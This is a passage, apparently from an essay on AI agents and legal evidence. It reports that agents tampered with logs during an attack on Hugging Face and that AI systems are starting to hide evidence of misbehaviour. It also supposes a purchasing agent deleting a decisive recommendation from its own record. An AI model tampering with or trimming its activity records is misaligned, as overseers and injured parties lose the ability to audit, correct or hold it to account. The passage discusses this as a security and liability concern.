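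Somebody also has to protect the records from the agents. METR and Redwood Research report that agents tried to tamper with logs during the attack on Hugging Face. METR has since warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and it recommends treating the tools that record their activity as critical to security. A purchasing agent has no obvious motive to falsify its history, but it may delete the recommendation that changed its decision when it shortens or summarises its own record to save space.

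Different parties hold the records, so a victim will seldom have all of them. The European directive deals with part of this problem by letting a court order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.
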